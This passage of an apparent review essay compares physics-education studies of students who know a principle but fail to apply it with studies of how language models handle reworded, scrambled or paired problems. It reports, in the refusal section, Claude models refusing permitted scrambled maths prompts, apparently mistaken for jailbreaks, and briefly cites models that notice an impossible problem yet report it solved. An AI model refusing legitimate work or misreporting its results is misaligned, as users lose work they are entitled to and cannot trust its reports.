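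Noise accounts for some of the changes too. Adding the statements about application corrected 47 of A.X K1's answers on the competing-rules questions but made 15 others wrong. The statements are unlikely to have misled it 15 times, so some of those 15 answers, and some of the 47, might have changed on a second attempt with the same prompt. The net gain was still significant for seven of the eight models.

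### When facts help only a model that reasons

Facts and reasoning can also depend on each other. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, wrote 4,800 questions that each require a complete list of things and several operations on it. To answer one of them, a model has to know all 88 official constellations, sort them into groups and compare the sizes of the groups. They tested 11 open models in four conditions:

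| | No list | Complete list supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 31.9% | 33.9% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 34.1% | 46.8% |

The list added 2.0 points with the ordinary prompt and 12.7 points with step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator who used only the ordinary prompt would therefore conclude that missing knowledge hardly mattered. Neither figure gives the share of failures caused by missing knowledge, because many questions evidently needed both the list and the reasoning. The same problem would arise with EngiBench, which also supplies knowledge in one of its variants, if a model had the facts but could not carry out the calculation.

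Zhang and colleagues also read 100 wrong answers from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They attributed 42 to incomplete knowledge, 38 to errors in using it, and 17 to not seeing what knowledge the question required, which is the closest of the three to recognition failure. Supplying a list of the required knowledge would help with both incomplete knowledge and not seeing what was required, so a gain in accuracy would not show which problem the list had fixed.

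### The same steps in another science

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines two problems as isomorphic if they have the same solution steps but come from different sciences and share no formulas, constants or other specialist facts. This is nearly the opposite of Singh's definition, in which paired problems need the same principle in different settings.

In one of their 144 pairs, 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K occupy 49.2 litres, and the model has to find the pressure. In the other problem, it has to find the pH of a weak acid from the acid's concentration, *C* = 0.10 M, and its dissociation constant, *K*ₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solutions are

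*P* = *nRT*/*V* = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atm

pH = −log √(*K*ₐ*C*) = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.9

Both problems require the model to recall a formula, substitute the values and calculate. If a model solves only the gas problem, Abdaljalil and colleagues infer that it lacks the chemistry knowledge needed for the other, because it has shown that it can carry out the steps. If the two problems shared a principle, as Singh's do, solving only one would suggest that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. The interpretation therefore depends on whether the pair actually keeps the knowledge or the reasoning the same.

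The match in this example is rough because the acid problem also needs a square root and a logarithm, and its formula is an approximation that works only if little of the acid dissociates. A model could know the formula and still fail because of the arithmetic.

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to test what reasoning modes improve. They made five comparisons between a reasoning version and a standard version. In two, they switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other three, they compared different models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. They counted a problem as a gain if the reasoning version solved it and the standard version did not. They argued that better reasoning should produce gains on both problems in a pair, while a gain on only one must come from better retrieval of that problem's facts.

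In 63 of the 69 cases where a pair showed any gain (91.3%), only one side improved. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short science problems, reasoning modes mainly help models retrieve knowledge.

### Why a one-sided gain says little about knowledge

Chance would produce almost the same result. The five comparisons yielded 75 gains. If the gains in each comparison had fallen at random among the 288 problems, both sides of a pair would have gained in only about two cases, and about 97% of the cases would have been one-sided. The observed figure was 91.3%, so gains on both sides were, if anything, more common than chance would predict, although four of the six cases where both sides gained came from a single comparison.

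Switching reasoning on also corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had missed without reasoning, but missed 20 that it had solved. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 9. Each model answered each problem only once per setting, so many of these changes may be random variation.

A problem also cannot count as a gain if the model already solved it with reasoning off, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did for 62% of the problems. Suppose it solved one problem in a pair with or without reasoning, and the other only with reasoning. The pair would count as evidence for better retrieval, even though reasoning might have improved the steps that the two problems share. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their figure an upper bound.

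Some of the pairs are not what they are meant to be. In one, liquid flows at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm across, and the model has to find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm across. In the partner problem, gas diffuses through a membrane whose area changes from 4 to 6 cm². In both cases the total flow is the same everywhere, so the flow per unit area falls as the area grows:

18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s

0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08 mol per cm² per second

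These two problems share a principle, so they are isomorphic in Singh's sense and don't meet the requirement that the knowledge be different. The pipe problem also has an extra step. It gives diameters, which the solver has to square, and anyone who forgets will get 12 m/s, one of the wrong options. The membrane problem gives the areas directly, so a model that solved only that problem might have forgotten to square the diameters in the pipe problem.

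Another pair uses the same statistics to ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, once for people's oxygen intake and once for the concentration of salt solutions. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both, which is right for oxygen but wrong for salt. The salt range runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it, so the probability is about 0.88. A model that solved both problems correctly would be marked right on oxygen and wrong on salt. Three language models had rated each pair, but the rule for accepting a pair did not require the key to be correct.

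Unusable responses also cause splits. About 30% of Qwen3-32B's responses were invalid in either mode, and counting only the problems with valid responses raised its accuracy from 37% to 54%. When Abdaljalil and colleagues removed invalid responses, the share of one-sided gains barely changed, but random gains would also be mostly one-sided in that smaller set.

o3-mini scored 36.8% on these problems, while GPT-4o-mini scored 61.5%. Abdaljalil and colleagues take this as a sign that o3-mini retrieves knowledge less efficiently. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini on harder science questions, so a fault in its output or in the marking is worth ruling out first.

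### Recognising a fact, recalling it and using it

Both designs depend on finding out whether a model has a particular piece of knowledge, and the answer can change with how the evaluator asks. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with fill-in-the-blank recall probes and multiple-choice recognition probes. When the model failed to recall a fact, it still passed the matching recognition probe 37.8% of the time. An evaluator who used only the recall probes would have counted all of these facts as missing.

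Some of the 37.8% may be guesswork. Jiang and colleagues asked each recognition question four times with the options in different positions. With four options, a model guessing at random would get any one version right 25% of the time, but all four less than 1% of the time. The share of the 37.8% that reflects hidden knowledge therefore depends on how many of the four versions the model had to get right.

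Larger models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article. They counted it as *known* only if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions asked about the fact in the same direction as the article, and two asked in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

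GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall without it. A model that misses a question may therefore have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it in response to that question.

The definitions may exaggerate this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all of four others. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as encoded and 0.9⁴ = 66% as known, a gap of 33 points even though the tests are equally hard.

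However, the definitions cannot explain why some kinds of question were harder than others. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could choose from a list. The leading models were nearly as likely to have encoded obscure facts as popular ones, yet their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 points worse. Calderon and colleagues therefore have good evidence that recall depends on how the question is asked, even if the exact size of the gap depends on their pass marks.

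A multiple-choice screening question can thus show that a model recognises a fact without showing that it could recall it for a target question without answer options. A model may also recall a fact and still fail to use it. Of the application questions that Qwen3-4B failed, it had recalled all the related facts that Jiang and colleagues tested in only 13.3%. In 29.1% it had neither recalled nor recognised them, and in the remaining 57.6% it had passed some of the probes. Only the 13.3% clearly resemble the students who pass a screening question and then miss the target, and even in those cases the application question may have needed a fact that the probes did not cover.

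## Competition mathematics in altered form and the strongest models

Small or old models had most of the large losses from renumbering and rewording, and the same changes might do little to the strongest models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested three leading closed models from early 2026 and five open ones. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the numbers, logic or answer. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, apparently because it refused to answer many of the altered problems.

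### Thirteen ways to disguise a problem

A program made the changes, and the team checked that another program could recover the original text. This rules out most of the errors that arise when a language model writes the variants. The table shows one change of each kind applied to "Let p be the least prime number".

| Kind of change | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | Double negatives, opposites, wrappers | Let p be the not not least not not prime not not number |
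| Two problems mixed together | By line, by word, by character | Let Let p ABCD be be the a least tetrahedron |
| Reversed order | Sentences, words, letters within words | number prime least the be p Let |
| Text laid out in a grid | Zigzag, rectangle, horizontal snake, vertical snake | Every second line runs backwards |

The prompt defined the new terms used in opposites and wrappers. A wrapper might turn "p" into "3(p)", which looks like multiplication without the definition. For every change except the double negatives, the prompt included the rule for undoing it and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. The closed models attempted each problem 8 times and the open models 16 times.

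All eight models handled substituted words fairly well. Changes to the order or layout did far more damage to the open models. Across all 13 changes, Nemotron-7B lost 53% on average and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero both when the characters of two problems alternated and when the text ran in a zigzag.

### A disguise or a second task

A person would easily understand "not not prime" and could cope with sentences in reverse order, but would have to work to decode a zigzag cipher. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for someone with pen and paper, but they report no trial with people, and it is easy to make mistakes when copying hundreds of characters out of a grid. A cipher therefore adds a second task, and failing at it does not show that a model's mathematics is brittle.

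The two snake layouts show how much decoding affects scores, since the mathematics was identical in both. When the text of the 2024 problems wound back and forth in rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and Qwen3 scored 16%. When it wound up and down in columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Every other line still reads normally in the row layout, but no line does in the column layout. Golikov and colleagues point out that scattered letters break up the tokens that models usually process.

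Golikov and colleagues scored only the final answers, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the model decoded the problem. They could easily have added a screening question that asked the model only to write out the decoded problem.

They also cut off responses at 32,000 tokens and counted the truncated ones as failures. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems written around a rectangle and solved none of them, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 on the vertical snake, so at most about 40% of its attempts could have reached it.

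Long reasoning may make models less accurate even when they decode a problem correctly. In a separate test, the models worked through several unaltered problems in a row, and all five open models did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. The closed models were less affected.

### When a model refuses

Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to comply with a forbidden request.

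Neither missing knowledge nor recognition failure explains the refusals. Claude could solve AIME problems in their ordinary form, so it knew the mathematics, and it didn't apply the wrong mathematics because it never started on the problem. Someone who needs an answer may reasonably score a refusal as zero, but an evaluator would be wrong to treat that zero as evidence of brittle reasoning.

Leaving the refusals out would create the opposite error by inflating Claude's score, because Claude mostly refused the prompts with scrambled characters and the remaining changes were easier. A fairer comparison would score every model on only the prompts that Claude answered and report the refusals separately.

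*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on very simple tasks and counted refusals separately. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts, but this lowered its main score from 67.4% to 63.0% because that score required 16 correct answers out of 16 on related prompts.

### Rewriting olympiad problems

Rewording problems without a cipher is closer to what physics education researchers do. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Renaming the variables lowered most models' scores by a few points at most. Deeper rewrites lowered OpenAI's o3 from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has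 a similar result for puzzles about the order of objects. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while fully rewriting them lowered GPT-5's accuracy by another 11.2 points. Deep rewrites can make a problem harder as well as less familiar, so these losses are not all due to brittleness.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops. It proposes a competition, linked to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which contestants predict, partly from a model's internal workings, whether a model that solved a problem would still solve it if the problem were changed. In the paper's examples, rephrasing a geometry problem lowered GPT-5.2's score from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

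Each of these results comes from a single problem, chosen to show that the changes can mislead models. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's about one time in eleven, and one as large as Gemini's more than one time in three, even before accounting for how the problems were chosen.

The proposal also includes the template for GPT-5.2's geometry problem, and this template can produce wrong answers. It takes the sides of a triangle, calculates the length of a segment BE as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and gives *m* + *n* as the answer. But its program considers only denominators below 1,000. The sides BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 40 meet the template's conditions and make BE equal to 162,756/10,915, so the right answer is 173,671, but the program returns 9,499. Unless the organisers discard such cases,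 a model that solves them correctly will look brittle. Rephrasing need not change the numbers, though, so this fault may not have contributed to GPT-5.2's drop in performance.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), an entry in the competition, examines which changes decided the organisers' labels. The organisers label a correct answer fragile if any one kind of change lowers accuracy by at least 25 points. On the olympiad problems, an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem was the decisive change in 43% of cases, while surface changes were decisive in 10% or fewer. These figures come from only seven problems, but they suggest that the labels mostly reflect something other than sensitivity to wording. When a premise contradicts the problem, the correct response is that no solution exists, so the model faces a different task.

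In all 20 pairs where two of the four small open models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. Ishraq and colleagues conclude that fragility depends more on the problem than on the model, but a faulty or unusually hard rewrite would produce the same agreement.

### Making the changes stronger by degrees

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, increased the severity of each change over up to five levels. She tested four models that were already old (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini) on the 100 grade-school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. She defined a model's "collapse" as the first level where its accuracy drops below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems.

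The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under paraphrase, typing errors, reformatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of typing errors. All four collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a fake system command.

The three stronger models also did badly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, flagging the impossibility 7% to 8% of the time, while Phi-4-mini, the weakest, flagged it 47% of the time. Golsefid's prompt told every model to return a final number, which may have discouraged the models that follow instructions most closely from objecting. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes newer models that notice an impossibility but still report the problem as solved.

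Golsefid's tests went through fixed levels of severity. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, instead searched for the variants that a particular model finds hardest. LPDS stands for logic-preserving difficulty scaling. The search starts from one variant of a template, changes one name or number at a time, and keeps the variants whose responses look least like the model's correct ones. It measures this by averaging the model's internal activations over a response to get a vector *H*, then calculating

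distance = (*H* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*H* − *μ*)

where *μ* and Σ are the mean and covariance of the same vectors for 200 correct responses. On the GSM-Symbolic templates, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 9.0% below its score on the original problems when the variants came from the search, compared with 2.2% when they were random. For Llama-3.1-70B, even the searched variants cost only 2.3%.

A wrong response usually looks different from a right one, so the search partly selects for failure. It can also try up to 3,840 variants per template, and a model will fail on some of those because it is arbitrarily sensitive to small edits. The result shows that failing variants exist but doesn't measure how often a user would meet one. Still, the variants were useful for training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on templates it had not trained on rose from 69.3% to 83.0% after training on the hardest third of the variants it had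 missed, compared with 72.9% after training on the easiest third.

### The newest models

Few tests that simply reword questions have been run on models released since mid-2026, and some of them are very small. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME lowered K2-Horizon-375B's score from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem.

The broadest evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who wrote 136 families of simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture or rearranging letters. Each family has four versions with the same logic, and each model attempted every version six times. They used these attempts to estimate how often a model would be right four times out of four on one version, and 16 times out of 16 across a family.

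| Model | One attempt | Four out of four on one version | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The stronger models lost less, the reverse of the trend that Thakur and colleagues inferred from BenchDrift. Repeating the same version hardly lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score, so it must have missed about 2% of the versions nearly every time rather than making random errors. It could still solve at least one version in every family.

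A brittle capability would produce that pattern, but many of the versions differ in their pictures as well as their words, and some pictures are harder to read. Misread images accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 attempts on the other three versions combined. In the families about mathematics and symbols, most of which have no pictures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5% on the strict 16-out-of-16 measure.

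Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one older model had failed, so the failure rates do not apply to simple tasks in general. Their checks also show how hard it is to write good variants. They threw out 115 of the 251 families that people could solve easily, because of ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, marking problems or variants that changed the logic.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that had changed and answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested more directly whether models choose a plausible wrong answer. In their puzzle, 12 laboratories have recorded experimental results, and an accident may have swapped every increase and decrease in some laboratories' records. If two laboratories ran the same experiment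 and their records disagree, exactly one of the two sets was swapped. The model has to work out which laboratories' records were swapped. There are 24 clues, and the best answer fits 23 of them while the second-best fits 22.

One version states the clues as formulas, so it works like a screening question. Another presents them as laboratory reports, with the results arranged so that the runner-up fits expected biology better. A third keeps the reports but removes this cue. Each model attempted the same 48 cases in every version.

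| Model | Formulas | Reports with the misleading cue | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% |

Claude Opus 5 must have solved at least 33 of the 48 cases as formulas but missed them in the reports with the cue. It chose the runner-up in 34 cases with the cue and in one without it, so its errors cluster much as the students' answers did on the friction question. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between reports with and without the cue could be due to chance.

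In two further versions, Zeevi and colleagues asked the models to first turn the misleading reports into a formal problem. Claude Opus 5 solved 44% of the cases in one version and 92% in the other, which added a sentence mentioning that two laboratories had run each experiment. That sentence did not reveal which reports belonged together or how to solve the puzzle, so Claude could evidently work out both itself. The result is therefore one of the clearest cases of recognition failure in a recent model.

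The runner-up leaves two clues unsatisfied, and the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent comparison. It is still not a foolish answer, because a biologically surprising record is some evidence that the record was swapped, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the clues is better science.

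## Whether remedies for students also work on models

Adding one sentence that gave away none of the solution let Claude Opus 5 solve many more of the laboratory puzzles, so the model probably already had what it needed. Physics education researchers reason the same way about students. If a student corrects an answer after a prompt that teaches no physics, the student probably had the knowledge but hadn't used it. But a remedy can also work by giving away part of the answer, getting the test-taker to spend longer on the question, or teaching something new.

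### A solved problem to learn from

In *Using Isomorphic Problems to Learn Introductory Physics*, Shih-Yin Lin and Chandralekha Singh gave 362 students a solved problem and asked them to use it to solve a new one. Half the students were taking a calculus-based course and half an algebra-based course. In the solved problem, a roller coaster car goes over the top of a round hump, and the solver has to find how heavy a girl in the car feels. In the new problem, a boy rides a tyre swing, and the solver has to find out whether the rope will hold.

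Both solutions use conservation of energy to find the speed *v*, then Newton's second law for motion in a circle of radius *r*. The acceleration is *v*²/*r* towards the centre of the circle. The centre is below the girl and above the boy, so one sign changes:

force on the girl from her seat = *mg* − *mv*²/*r*

tension in the boy's rope = *mg* + *mv*²/*r*

For a 30 kg boy who drops 13 m on a 15 m rope, *mg* is about 300 N and *mv*²/*r* is about 520 N. The tension is their sum, 820 N, well below the rope's limit of 2,500 N. A student who copies the minus sign gets −220 N, which is impossible for a rope. Some students who noticed this reversed both signs.

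The table shows the average scores out of 10 on the swing problem.

| What the students did | Calculus course | Algebra course |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the swing problem without help | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Studied the solved problem, handed it back, then solved both | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Tried the swing problem, then tried again with the solved problem beside them | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Had the solved problem from the start, with extra hints | 6.7 | 5.6 |

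In the algebra course, all three kinds of help raised scores significantly. Without help, 26% of the students scored zero because they equated the tension with an energy. They may never have known the method, so the solved problem could have taught it to them.

In the calculus course, only the students who tried the problem first improved significantly. The number with the right formula rose from 13 to 26 out of 34, and their average score was higher than the 8.4 that physics graduate students got without help. Lin and Singh think the first attempt made students compare the solution with their own ideas. But these students had two attempts, and no group tried twice without the solved problem, so the extra time may account for some of the gain. The scores for the group with extra hints are not strictly comparable either, because its students lost up to two points for misjudging a dialogue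 about centripetal force. This could have lowered the group's average in the calculus course by about 0.6 points.

Seeing that the problems were alike did not guarantee success. The students had to describe the similarities before solving the swing problem, and their descriptions did not correlate with their ability to solve it. One student named conservation of energy as a shared principle but then did not use it.

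A second study made copying harder. Lin and Singh (2016), in *Using an Isomorphic Problem Pair to Learn Introductory Physics*, gave 382 students a solved problem about a boy who jumps onto a snowboard and slides up a hill. The new problem has two equal balls of putty on strings. One swings down from a height *h*₀, hits the other and sticks to it, and the solver has to find how high they rise together. The solution has three steps:

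1. Conservation of energy gives the first ball's speed at the bottom, *v* = √(2*gh*₀).
2. Conservation of momentum gives the speed just after the collision, *v*/2, because the moving mass has doubled.
3. Conservation of energy gives the final height, (*v*/2)²/(2*g*) = *h*₀/4.

The snowboard solution covers only the second and third steps. Many students instead assumed that no mechanical energy was lost in the collision, which gives *h*₀/2.

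None of the three kinds of help made a significant difference in the calculus course, where scores were 6.3 without help and between 6.4 and 7.3 with it. In the algebra course, the average rose from 2.5 to between 4.4 and 5.4. The solved problem evidently reminded algebra students of conservation of momentum, since the share who left it out fell from 50% to between 10% and 28%. But at most 24% of any algebra group found the three-step structure. In the group told to expect to use conservation of energy twice, 29% wrote something close to the snowboard solution, compared with 2% of those who had never seen it.

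For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the solved problem is a worked example in the prompt. The eight solved copies that Mirzadeh and colleagues put before the kiwi problem helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Their comparison prompt also had eight worked examples, so the gains did not come simply from having examples. This is a better control than Lin and Singh had.

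A model could succeed on the kiwi problem by repeating the steps of a solved example, but that strategy fails on the swing and putty problems. A test closer to the student experiments would give the model a solved problem and require it to change one detail of the solution, such as the sign of *mv*²/*r*, to solve a new one. Success would show that the model can adapt a method, but not that it knew the method beforehand, because the example states it. To test that, the evaluator would first have to ask for the principle in a separate prompt.

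### Asking related questions together

Ives and Stang (2019), in *Using cueing from question pairs to engage students in reflective thinking*, asked students about two concepts that they often confuse, such as force and acceleration in a collision. Some students got only one of the questions, and others got both with the same introduction. Students who got the pair were 7.2 times more likely to answer correctly (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 10.9).

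The figure of 7.2 is almost certainly an odds ratio, because it comes from a logistic regression, which estimates odds. If 30% of students answered a question correctly on its own, multiplying the odds by 7.2 would raise that to about 76%. Multiplying the probability by 7.2 would give more than 100% for any question that more than 14% of students got right alone, and random guessing among five options already gives 20%.

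The two questions in each pair need different concepts, so they are not isomorphic. A car and a truck exert equal forces on each other when they collide, but the lighter car accelerates more. A student who sees only the question about force may answer "the car" because the car is visibly more affected. When a question about acceleration follows, the student can use that idea there instead, and may also suspect that the two answers differ. The second question is therefore a hint, although it states no physics. The effect was larger for students who were less inclined to reflect, which fits the view that many of them already knew the difference between force and acceleration.

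Pairing isomorphic questions is a less reliable remedy. Singh's students gained a good deal from a related question when nothing misled them, but little or nothing when the second question involved friction. A question about a cable gives students no reason to doubt the friction formula, whereas one about acceleration can show them that the force differs from what the formula gives.

An evaluator can easily put both questions in one prompt, but the test would need careful controls. A model's answer to the first question becomes part of the text it uses for the second, so an early mistake could carry over. A longer prompt can also hurt performance by itself, as it did when Golikov and colleagues gave open models several competition problems in a row. Those problems were unrelated, so the experiment does not show how an isomorphic question would affect the next answer. To find out, an evaluator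 could ask the target question after its screening question and, in a separate prompt, after an unrelated question of equal length. If the model did better on the target after the screening question, and had also passed the screening question on its own, the result would favour recognition failure as the explanation for its errors on the target.

### Giving students a reason to doubt

Speirs and colleagues tested whether students who answer incorrectly need more of the right facts or a reason to doubt their first idea. They used the graph with crossing lines and three versions of it from other areas of physics. They randomly assigned students either to answer an ordinary multiple-choice question or to build an argument by dragging statements into order from a list. Every factual statement on the list was true, and several, such as "velocity is the slope of a position graph", led to the right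 answer.

| Topic | Right, ordinary question | Right, with statements | Crossing point, ordinary question | Crossing point, with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 44% | 57% | 30% | 29% |
| Potential energy | 38% | 43% | 58% | 51% |
| Electric potential | 44% | 73% | 45% | 21% |
| Magnetic flux | 59% | 66% | 40% | 28% |

The statements clearly drew students away from the crossing point only on the electric potential question. More students answered the velocity question correctly, but the gain came from students who would otherwise have said the speeds were never equal. Up to 56% of the students who still chose the crossing point on the velocity question used a statement that supports the right answer in their argument for the wrong one. The potential energy and magnetic flux questions had fewer than 90 students in each group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit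 on them.

For the problem with two boxes on rough surfaces, Speirs and colleagues gave half the students a list with one added statement, that the coefficient of static friction is not relevant.

| | Right without the statement | Right with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed the screening question** | 60% of 40 | 90% of 39 |
| **Failed the screening question** | 39% of 41 | 41% of 46 |

The added statement is a strong hint because the boxes differ only in their coefficients, so a student who accepts the statement can conclude that friction is equal without balancing any forces. But if students had used it this way, those who failed the screening question should have gained too, and they did not. Among those who passed, the share who reached the right answer by clearly correct reasoning was also higher with the statement (82%) than without it (50%).

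This is good evidence for recognition failure, because Speirs and colleagues assigned the statement at random and it helped the students to whom the diagnosis applies. But the groups were small, and chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two gains about one time in 20. The study also tested supporting and refuting facts on different questions, so it does not compare them directly.

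Supplied facts seem to help models more, as they did in KLEAR, although there they probably also acted as a hint. For models, the equivalent of the refuting statement would be a sentence saying that a tempting detail is irrelevant, for example that the size of the kiwis does not affect the count. Like the students' statement, it would be informative only if it helped models that passed a screening question more than models that failed it.

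### Arguing for an answer you did not choose

Kellar tried to make students reconsider their answers without telling them which feature to ignore. Simply asking whether these were consistent did little. In one version of the pulse questions, 118 students gave inconsistent answers and only 31 of them noticed.

In the final version, students read two fictional students' arguments about the pulse and worked out how each would answer the target question. They then chose whether to reconsider their own answers. Kellar used a similar exercise for the two friction boxes.

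| | Pulse question | Friction boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 632 | 232 |
| Right before | 207 (33%) | 148 (64%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 112 | 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22 | 7 |
| Right after | 297 (47%) | 180 (78%) |

Random switching would not produce these figures. The pulse question had three options, so a student who switched at random from a wrong answer would pick the right one half the time. If all the students had been equally likely to switch, about as many would have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but the actual ratio was five to one.

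But the exercise also helped many students who had failed the screening question. Among students who were wrong about the pulse and chose to reconsider, 53% of those who had passed the screening question corrected their answers, as did 34% of those who had failed it. The group that had failed was larger and made 66 of the 112 corrections. On the friction boxes, 48% of the initially wrong students who had passed the screening question corrected their answers, compared with 44% of those who had failed it, which is no measurable difference.

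If the exercise had only prompted reflection, the students without the knowledge should have gained little. Kellar acknowledges that it may have taught some physics, and the friction results suggest that it did. Of the students who were initially wrong, 59% of those who correctly worked out both fictional students' answers went on to correct their own, compared with 21% of the others. Speirs and colleagues had given students only a statement about the same boxes, and those who failed the screening question gained almost nothing from it, whereas Kellar's dialogue gave students an argument to learn from. Alternatively, the screening question may have misclassified some students who had the knowledge.

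Kellar's before-and-after figures also lack a comparison group that reconsidered without the dialogue. In a later term, some students got a version without the dialogue. Of those who had been wrong about the boxes, 48% wanted to reconsider, compared with 72% of those who had read the dialogue. Kellar warns that students' use of AI chatbots probably affected that term's data.

Mays, Stetzer and Lindsey (2021), in *Supporting student construction of alternative lines of reasoning*, went further and had students build arguments for both the right answer and the common wrong one. The study used the crossing lines and a similar list of true statements. Among 198 students who had passed the screening questions, the share answering correctly rose from 83% to 91%. Of the 33 who had been wrong, 18 corrected themselves.

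The exercise taught no new physics to students who could already read a speed from a slope, so this result fits recognition failure. However, the exercise also narrowed four options to two, and there was again no comparison group. Students whose argument for the right answer linked the slope to velocity were more likely to correct their answers (13 of 18) than the rest (5 of 15). With so few students, that difference is only suggestive.

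### Paraphrasing, checking and longer reasoning in models

Self-paraphrasing resembles these exercises because it makes the model go over the question again before answering. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues had seven models write several paraphrases of a question and then answer with the paraphrases in view. They used part of SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that grades wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. Six of the seven models gave more right answers, and the researchers suggest that the paraphrases help a model retrieve knowledge it already has.

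The last two columns of the table show how often a model was right when it did attempt an answer.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right when attempted, before | Right when attempted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% | 45% | 49% |
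| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% | 54.0% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 21.8% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% | 5% | 5% |

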